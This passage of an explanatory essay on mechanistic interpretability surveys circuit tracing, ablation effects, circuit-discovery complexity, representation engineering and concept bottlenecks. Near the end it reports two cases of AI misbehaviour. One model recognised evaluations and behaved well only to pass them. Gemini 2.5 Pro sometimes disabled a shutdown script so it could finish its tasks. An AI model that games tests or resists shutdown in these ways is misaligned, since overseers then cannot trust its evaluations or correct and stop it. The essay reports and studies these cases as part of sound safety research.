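Features describe the activations that pass through a network. The weights are what turn one activation into the next, and parameter decomposition tries to divide them directly. The idea is to write the network's weights *W* as a sum of components:

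*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the conditions that the components should meet. They should add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates this:

| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
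| Component 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Suppose the layer receives only inputs in which the two numbers are equal or exactly opposite. Component 1 then produces the whole output for (1, 1), which is (4, 4), and component 2 produces the whole output for (1, −1), which is (2, −2). Each component responds to only one kind of input, while all four of the original weights affect the output for both kinds. If the layer also receives inputs such as (1, 0), which activate both components, the division is less useful.

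*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) used the original version of the method to divide three toy networks. It listed the amount of computing required and the method's sensitivity to its settings among the problems still to solve. A later version is more practical because it uses the simplest possible components and learns which ones matter for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* builds on that version, but the networks are still small, so the method's main attraction for now is that it looks for parts in the mechanism itself.

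### Reading activations as words

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers made more progress with large models by asking which of a model's internal states it could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer *l*, it averages the effect that a slight change in the activations *h*ₗ has on the final activations, now or later in the text, across a thousand prompts:

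*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, this method showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

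The researchers use the term J-space for the part of an activation that consists of a few such word directions. To test how much it matters, they had the model think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each alternative item into its J-space component and the remainder, scaled both to the same size, and used each to replace the model's choice. The J-space component put the alternative among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The J-space component typically made up only 6–7% of the representation.

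The lens picks out directions that affect the model's words, so it isn't surprising that they affect what it reports. A more informative result is that, with the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, which suggests that the J-space has a distinct function. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, and the lens covers only concepts that match a single token.

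Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in whole sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, two models are trained together, one to turn an activation into a description and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's descriptions allowed the second model to recover 75% of the variation in activations, and that a replication on a Qwen model reached 70%. These scores are high, but they don't guarantee that the descriptions are true, because a false sentence doesn't lower the score if the second model learns to ignore it.

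### Compensation after an ablation

Researchers often test a proposed part by removing it, but the results can be hard to interpret in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is imperfect and noisy but can still hide the importance of the removed part. The compensation is also puzzling, because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use and backup parts would seem to waste weights.

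*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that, in the cases it studied, no backups switch on when part of the network is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the score for the answer "true", and a later neuron, which the paper calls a counterweight, always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. The score is 7. If a researcher removes the first neuron, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 7 to zero. Someone who knew that the first neuron contributed 10 points directly would conclude that the network had repaired 3 points of damage, when in fact the later neuron had stopped subtracting 3 points.

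To tell a counterweight from a backup, they varied the signal gradually. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal separating true from false. They then set these neurons to different levels *λ*, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough and then switch on. A counterweight's contribution *E* should change steadily along a straight line:

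*E*(*λ*) = *b* + *γλ*

Here *b* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and *γ* is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded reliably to the signal. Fifty-two of them were counterweights, and the other 16 passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three levels and used them to predict the contributions at two other levels, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. They could also estimate from the weights alone which units would respond most strongly.

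The study covers one true-or-false task in models with 7 to 9 billion weights, plus one well-known circuit in the much older GPT-2. Some other smooth curves might also fit the levels it tested, and the response no longer follows the line once the signal is more than fully reversed. If the explanation holds more widely, compensation makes it less difficult to find parts than it first appeared. The interaction effect in the example is 7 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −3, but it comes from a fixed relation that researchers can measure. A single ablation still gives a misleading figure for the neuron's direct contribution, so the gradual test is better.

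### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in a neural network can each reproduce the same behaviour, so researchers who find one may be wrong to assume that it is the explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

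The extra labels can come from the choice of threshold for calling a neuron "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. An investigator who sets the threshold at 0.5 will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets it at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. Both labels fit the neuron, and the rest of the circuit may not determine which is right.

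The 85 circuits are less troubling than the labels. In the building with two backup pumps, a search for sets of parts that could supply the full flow would find three: each pump alone and both together. All three results would be correct, but they wouldn't show how the building normally gets its water. Similarly, a circuit that works with the rest of the network deleted may not be the one that produces the output when the network is intact.

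The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits increased from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. But networks of a fixed size had fewer explanations when they learned several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Training a network for many tasks may leave it with less spare capacity and so fewer ways to do each one. Large language models are much bigger and trained on far more tasks, so these experiments don't show which effect is stronger in them.

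Méloux and colleagues note that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest that researchers could require more of an explanation, such as a causal reason for everything the circuit leaves out, or accept several explanations if each is useful for prediction and control. The second option suits someone who wants to correct an error in the model's output. It works less well for someone who wants to know whether a model planned to deceive its users, because two circuits that predict the same answers could differ on that point.

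### Modules that form during training

A network can still have parts despite these problems, and researchers have found some that behave much like modules. The clearest example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first narrows the answer to the nineties, only 95 fits both. Each pathway does its own job relatively independently. Lindsey and colleagues also found the same addition features active in quite different contexts that required a sum.

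In the Dallas experiment, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features had the opposite result. This double dissociation is good evidence that different features have different functions, but not that the pathways are completely separate. Haiku also uses many of the same features for different languages, and does so more than a smaller model does.

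Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of a task can depend on a few neurons. When they reversed the signal in the one or two main neurons, the models lost between 53% and 57% of their ability to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary training had therefore put more than half of this ability into one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. The rest depended on other parts of the network, so even in this unusually concentrated case, those neurons are not the whole mechanism.

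These examples show that modules can form, but not how much of a network is modular. Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where their method worked, and they call the selection biased. They also found that almost every prompt activates several pathways in parallel, which sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes compete. When they asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway promoted "basketball" because of the name and another promoted sports in general because of the word "sport". Networks that researchers train specifically to be modular are easier to divide, but they don't show how modular other networks are.

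### How much researchers can explain, and at what cost

There is no single figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, because their measures count different things.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graph gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Tokens for which the replacement model, without error terms, made the same top prediction | 50% | A small 18-layer model |
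| Influence on each important step that comes from features and not error terms | 80% | The same small model |
| Influence that travels from the prompt to the answer through features alone | 61% | The same small model |

The first figure is closest to what most people mean by explaining behaviour, but it is generous. It rests on the researchers' own judgement, and they say even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50% figure comes from a deliberately hard test that used only tokens the original model predicted correctly but without great confidence.

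The last two figures differ because some influence is lost at each step. A path from the prompt to the answer has 2.3 steps on average, so if each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% should remain at the end. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path has 3.7 steps, and 37% remains. Better features and shorter paths both preserve more of the influence, but shorter paths increase the risk of skipping steps that the original model takes.

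Graphs also explain less when they are made smaller and easier to read. For one prompt about initials, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score (third row of the table) of 0.87, the standard version with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

Training the tools takes a lot of computation. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22%. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary for one layer usually has more weights than the layer itself. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models, but the models it lists have only a few billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limited its analysis to the 7,500 most influential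 features per prompt, partly because larger graphs barely fit in a computer's memory.

Once the tools exist, the method mainly requires expert time. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, not counting the experiments that check it. If the unsuccessful prompts take as long as the successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours and covers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, but human experts still worked out the final circuit.

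## Whether neural networks are too complex to explain part by part

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each account took hours of expert work. Some researchers expect better tools to speed this up. Others think a neural network is the wrong kind of system to explain through its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued for the second view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and helped to develop the method they recommend instead. Their argument has four premises:

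1. Today's AI models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components.
2. Scientists understand complex systems from higher-level regularities. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and nobody could shrink them to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases on which safety often depends.
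4. More than a decade of research on the internal parts of networks has brought almost nothing of practical value.

They conclude that laboratories and funders should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and study models from the top down.

### When a network meets the criteria for complexity

The truth of the first premise depends on what the network is doing. James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner call a system complex only if it has very many interacting elements, no central control, feedback, and some exchange with its surroundings. It must also show at least one typical result of these conditions, such as order that nobody imposed or the ability to survive damage.

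| Condition | Computing one token | Writing a long answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many interacting elements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No central control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | No | Yes, through the text | Yes, through corrections to the weights |
| Exchange with surroundings | Only the initial input | Yes, if the model uses tools or talks to people | Yes, through the training data |

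When a typical language model computes one token, signals move only forward, from each layer to the next. A researcher can stop the calculation at any layer, and the activations there determine the rest of the calculation. Nobody can do this with a brain, where most connections between visual regions run in both directions.

A model that writes a long answer has feedback, because each token becomes part of the next input, like the recurrent networks that Cilliers exempted when he judged that people could reduce networks to rules. But the text so far and the fixed weights determine every activation, so all the feedback passes through text that people can read. Predicting the exact answer is still hard, because even a researcher who could predict each token with 99% accuracy would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting a whole 1,000-token answer right. They might still predict reliably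 whether the answer would be polite or correct.

Training meets all the conditions. However, a person can explain what a finished network does without describing how training produced it, just as a doctor can explain how a heart pumps without retracing its evolution.

Even without feedback, a single calculation can be hard to explain, because nonlinear interactions between neurons can hide what each part does. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) concludes from similar experiments that circuits are unlikely to explain networks fully, even in principle, because each layer seems to refine the previous layer's result slightly instead of carrying out a separate step.

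A network's ability to survive the loss of a layer is weak evidence that it lacks distinct parts. A building with two backup pumps keeps its water when one fails, even though each pump is a separate part. Gradual refinement is a more serious difficulty. If twenty layers each improve an estimate a little, describing what the twelfth does will explain little, and a researcher will need parts that extend across several layers. The first premise is therefore true of training and of models in use, but only partly true of the calculation that most circuit research tries to explain.

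### How life scientists explain complex systems

Investigators do need units larger than the smallest ones, as the second premise says, but these larger units can also be parts. Climate modellers ignore single molecules and calculate how air moves between boxes of atmosphere. Biochemists explain fermentation by what each reaction contributes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer Hendrycks and Hiscott in this way, arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and that a researcher who looks for them need not treat the lowest level as the most important. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts, since different divisions may suit different purposes.

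Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, go further and recommend biology as the model for studying AI. In their view, ordinary explanation methods each answer a narrow question, such as which inputs influenced a decision, and together the answers rarely explain how the system works. Life scientists solve this problem by coordinating their methods. They divide an activity into simpler tasks, look for the parts that perform them, intervene on those parts, and revise their account when the results don't fit.

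Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. For each neuron in the first five layers, Olah's team generated an image that strongly activated it, then sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. The team also traced the connections from neurons that responded to curves back towards the input. Neurons that detected simple stripes fed into others that detected short lines, which fed into the curve detectors.

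The team also considered whether these neurons recognised particular curved objects rather than curves in general. Tests with artificial images counted against this, because the response did not depend on a curve's colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One member of the team also set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights and other parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works.

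Kästner and Crook use this case to answer the objection that large models have too many weights to explain. Patterns recur, so one account of a family of neurons covers all its members, and researchers don't have to explain everything down to single weights. Critics also object that biologists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply, much as the neuroscientist Beren did, that networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. They also say that researchers can choose to build networks that are easier to study. In their view, networks can be decomposed to different degrees, and researchers have to find out how far by trying with each one.

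The curve circuit is good evidence that this strategy can succeed. But it lies in the early layers of an image classifier, where the parts detect shapes that people already have words for. Finding out why a language model misled someone may require concepts that nobody has yet. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent them, as biologists have often done.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from human psychology that it seems ambitious to expect a complete account of an AI's reasoning, since drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. The example shows that people have poor access to their own reasons, but it is little evidence of what an outside investigator could learn from a complete record of every activation.

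### Explaining one behaviour or compressing the whole model

A paragraph of text takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if anyone could summarise a model's behaviour in a paragraph, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

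Exceptions to a simple rule add up quickly. Suppose a one-line rule correctly predicts a model's decision in 99% of a million possible cases. Naming one case in a million takes about 20 bits, so a plain list of the 10,000 exceptions takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is about the length of 4,000 words of text. Anyone who keeps only the rule loses the cases in which the model is most likely to surprise them.

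However, most researchers want to explain particular behaviours, not to find a paragraph that could replace the model. The explanation of a behaviour can be much shorter than the information the model uses to produce it. If part of a model worked like a table of countries and capitals, "it looks up the country and gives the capital" would explain thousands of answers without listing any of them.

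Looking inside a network can also help people understand exceptions. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why the label mattered more than the fruit.

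The third premise is a stronger objection to a general claim, such as "this model never deceives its users". Such a claim covers every possible input, including all the exceptions, so no collection of explained examples can establish it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that understanding involves compression, but only of a certain kind. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but doesn't make the contents easier to understand. They want explanations of how a network handles new cases, and accept that it may have memorised some answers. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless people can understand the methods that networks learn for handling new cases, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe much the same idea as an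 assumption, and neither side has proved its view.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A neural network may have a short explanation that is too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, simple feedforward networks that also form the MLP layers of transformers.

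One problem is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one known input when the rest of the network is removed. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about eight million years to try them all. Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work, but the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed circuit is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

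The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, because then even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. The difficulty remains in networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that several standard kinds of approximation cannot avoid it.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so. To find one, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. Removing none leaves the output intact and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit might still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

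Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some disappointing results. A popular automated method tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal has little effect. It runs too quickly to solve the hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can match a network on the test examples but fail on other inputs, and they can include parts the network does not need.

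Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to distinguish four grades of minimality. A network has six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Part 1 outputs *x*₂. Parts 2 and 3 both output *x*₁, parts 4 and 5 both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Equal values cancel, so the result is always *x*₂.

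| Grade | What the circuit guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 pass every test that removes one part at a time, although removing parts 2 and 3 together would do no harm. The subset-minimal circuit shares no parts with the smallest one, so a circuit may not be the only explanation even if no part or group of parts can be removed from it without harm.

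Hadad and colleagues also developed methods that prove a circuit stays close to the network throughout a continuous range of inputs. In their tests, tiny changes to the inputs made the network disagree with circuits that other methods had chosen from sample inputs. Their proofs cover only regions around chosen images. Stronger grades of minimality also take more computation. For 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten tests, while finding a locally minimal one may take up to a million.

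Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case. Drawing up a timetable can also be NP-hard, yet schools do it every year. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers can translate the NP-complete versions of their problem into a standard logic puzzle, for which good software exists. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but they don't think researchers should give up. Their results support Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly on guarantees about a whole model, and much less on explanations of single behaviours.

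### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead. It starts from a concept that people care about, such as honesty, and looks for a matching pattern across many neurons. Zou and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, compare it to the view in neuroscience that thought depends on the activity of whole populations of cells. They cite Anderson's *More Is Different* in support, though Anderson doubted that a whole could be predicted from its parts, not that it could be explained by them.

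The basic method has four steps:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the concept. One might tell the model to answer honestly and the other to answer dishonestly.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations in one layer.
3. They subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes most of what the two prompts have in common.
4. They use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. They first reverse the sign of every second difference, so that the direction the pairs share stands out as variation.

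Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. Suppose that, in a layer with two neurons, honest prompts always shift the activations by (1.2, 1.6) compared with dishonest ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the honesty direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). To read how strongly an activation *R* expresses honesty, a researcher calculates the dot product *R*·*v*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The researcher can also change the activation:

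| Operation | New activation | Honesty reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add *v* | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| Subtract *v* | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Remove the direction: *R* − (*R*·*v*)*v* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Changing activations in this way is called steering, and the direction a researcher adds or subtracts is a steering vector.

Zou and colleagues tested the reading step on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 chat models, which are now outdated, chose the right answer 32% of the time on average under the usual scoring. They reached 47% when asked to rate how true each answer was, and 57–61% when the researchers read the truthfulness direction instead. For the middle-sized model, however, reading the direction with one set of examples gave 49.6%, slightly less than the 50.3% from asking.

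Reading a concept accurately from a direction shows only that the two are correlated. To find out whether the model uses the direction, Zou and colleagues recommend strengthening or weakening it, removing it to see what fails, and putting it back to see what recovers. Even a direction that passes these tests may represent something other than the intended concept. For example, if the true statements in the examples always have the answer "yes", researchers may extract a direction for saying "yes". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering vectors built from labelled examples are vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

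Steering can also have unintended effects. If politeness has the direction (1, 0) in the example above, adding *v* also raises the politeness reading by 0.6. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing tests as fragmented and notes that a leading benchmark covers 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on fluency and on following instructions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why steering vectors often fail and the limits of treating concepts as straight lines.

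Representation engineering therefore still depends on parts. Its directions are features, which researchers find by starting from a known concept instead of sorting through a dictionary. It also assumes a form of near decomposability, in which researchers can adjust one direction without disturbing the others too much. Zou and colleagues present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Kästner and Crook count it as an example because they define the field broadly, as a coordinated search for the patterns behind a network's behaviour. Representation engineering leaves out how earlier layers compute a direction and how later layers use it. That makes it much quicker than tracing a circuit, but someone who wants to know why a model became dishonest in one conversation may need those steps.

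### What the research has achieved

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their fourth premise with a list of disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, hardly changed when researchers filled some of a network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear role until researchers tried different text. After months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers identified components behind one task, but these components worked less well when the format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

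The list shows that many early claims were too strong. But saliency maps relate inputs to outputs and do not identify internal mechanisms, so we can learn little about circuits from their failure. Interpretability researchers found several of the other problems by testing their own methods, as a working field should.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued the opposite a month before Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He predicted that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model. He argued that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that a real MRI scan shows activity in brain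 regions and cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison favours their own approach.

Amodei admitted that researchers had far to go. They had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so they may have found 3% or less. He was encouraged by an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several of the others found it, some with interpretability tools. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how those teams would have done without the tools.

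A more practical success followed later in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This shows that the original 0% was misleading, but 8% is not a precise estimate of the model's behaviour outside a test, since steering may have altered other behaviour as well.

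This result is evidence against the claim that studying models' internals has achieved almost nothing. But the tool that worked was a single direction, a simple method of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the case to explain why it changed course. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. It now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and find a related task on which they can measure success with today's models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning.

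*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates this with an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems after being told that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

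The team's view of sparse autoencoders is also more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott's. It gave them lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much investment, but it still rates them highly for discovering things that nobody was looking for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda (2025) argued for tying research to measurable tasks. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him that September, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods and praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

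The main laboratories had taken different directions by 2026. Anthropic continued to develop ambitious tools, though its Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders describe activations in words instead of tracing every connection, which is closer to the level that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. These tools don't yet meet the 2027 goal, because the lens covers only concepts that match a single token and the autoencoders' descriptions can be false. OpenAI's researchers had trained networks with most of the connections removed, so that there would be fewer to trace.

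Google DeepMind's change of course drew criticism from both sides. One commenter, who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field for following its leaders too readily. Another feared that a focus on measurable results would discourage the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team agreed that some researchers should continue curiosity-driven work but thought the field already had too much of it.

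### Where the sides differ and what could decide it

Nobody in this dispute wants to explain a model one weight at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott would allow some mechanistic research to continue, and Amodei did not claim that his scan already existed. Calling networks complex does little to distinguish the two sides, because Kästner and Crook also call them complex but reach the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Hiscott.

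They do disagree about whether people can understand the mechanisms behind the behaviours that matter for safety. Researchers could test this by using an explanation to predict what a model will do in unusual cases chosen by someone else. If people with the explanation predict no better than people who have seen only the model's past behaviour, Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about exceptions is justified. If they repeatedly predict better on large models, that would support explanatory optimism, at least for those behaviours.

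Researchers also disagree about whether circuits add anything useful to directions and probes. The exercise with planted flaws could answer this if the organisers gave teams equal time but different tools. One group would study only behaviour, another would also use probes and steering, and a third would have circuit tracing as well. The organisers should include flaws that nobody would think to look for, because researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it.

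Researchers also disagree about whether explaining networks part by part will stay practical as models grow. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that it won't, while Kästner and Crook hope that findings from one model will transfer to the next. Researchers could record how many hours each explanation takes for successively larger models, and how often a circuit from one model reappears in its successor. If the hours rise steeply and few circuits reappear, the top-down approach will be a better use of research time, even if circuits are real.

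Evidence alone cannot settle how much assurance is enough. A laboratory that wants more confidence in its next model can combine several imperfect methods, as Nanda suggests. But if a regulator demands proof that a model will never deceive anyone, that proof must cover every possible input, and Adolfi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that finding circuits will provide one for large networks in general.

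## Building AI systems from parts that can be understood

Explaining a finished network is hard partly because nobody designed it to be explained. A designer can instead restrict a network before training, or change what training rewards, so that the result is closer to a complicated system than to a complex one. Adolfi and colleagues' results describe the hardest networks to explain that could exist, which a designer can try to avoid building. These methods usually reduce accuracy or require more computing power, and they don't always produce the intended parts.

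### Rudin's argument and the price of interpretability

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop relying on post hoc explanations for important decisions and instead build models they can follow from the start. In *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues quote her objection that many explanation methods merely "show trends in how predictions are related to the features". If such a method agrees with a bank's model on 90% of loan applications, one applicant in ten receives reasons that lead to a different decision from the one the bank made.

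Rudin also rejected the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Her case was strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and income, where a short list of rules is often about as accurate as a neural network. Her argument is harder to apply to photographs and text, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself.

Designers have since applied the idea to language models, and the resources required depend on how much of the model people need to follow. Adding a readable layer near the output takes fairly few extra resources, while making the connections readable throughout the network takes an extremely large amount.

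### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and another part computes the answer from those scores alone. A model that identifies birds might first score "red breast" and "thin beak", then add up the scores with different weights for each species. If it wrongly gives a robin a low score for "red breast", a person can correct the score and see whether the answer changes. Developers need labels for both the concepts and the species, and training penalizes errors in both.

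The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose a network scores "sports" at 0.9 for an article about men's football and 0.8 for one about women's football. If a later layer adds 10 × (sports − 0.85) to the score for the word "he", it raises that score by 0.5 for the men's article and lowers it by 0.5 for the women's. Someone reading the concept scores would see that both articles are about sport, but not that gender had affected the result.

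Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would close this channel, because both articles would then add 1.5 to the score for "he". Developers can also use rounding to test whether the scores contain more information than a yes or no for each concept. If they do, rounding may make the model much less accurate, though some of the lost information may be legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept applies.

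Leakage is likely because no list of named concepts covers everything in a text. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2024 design that adds a second channel for unnamed concepts. Training pushes the two channels to carry different information, which makes the network less likely to encode extra information in the named concepts' scores. The drawback is that nobody can say what the second channel carries.

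### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights built around such a layer. The model learns by restoring words hidden in a text, instead of always predicting the next word. To train it, the company first needed concept labels. Its labelling system, Atlas, reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to about 33,000 concepts and used them to label more than a trillion tokens.

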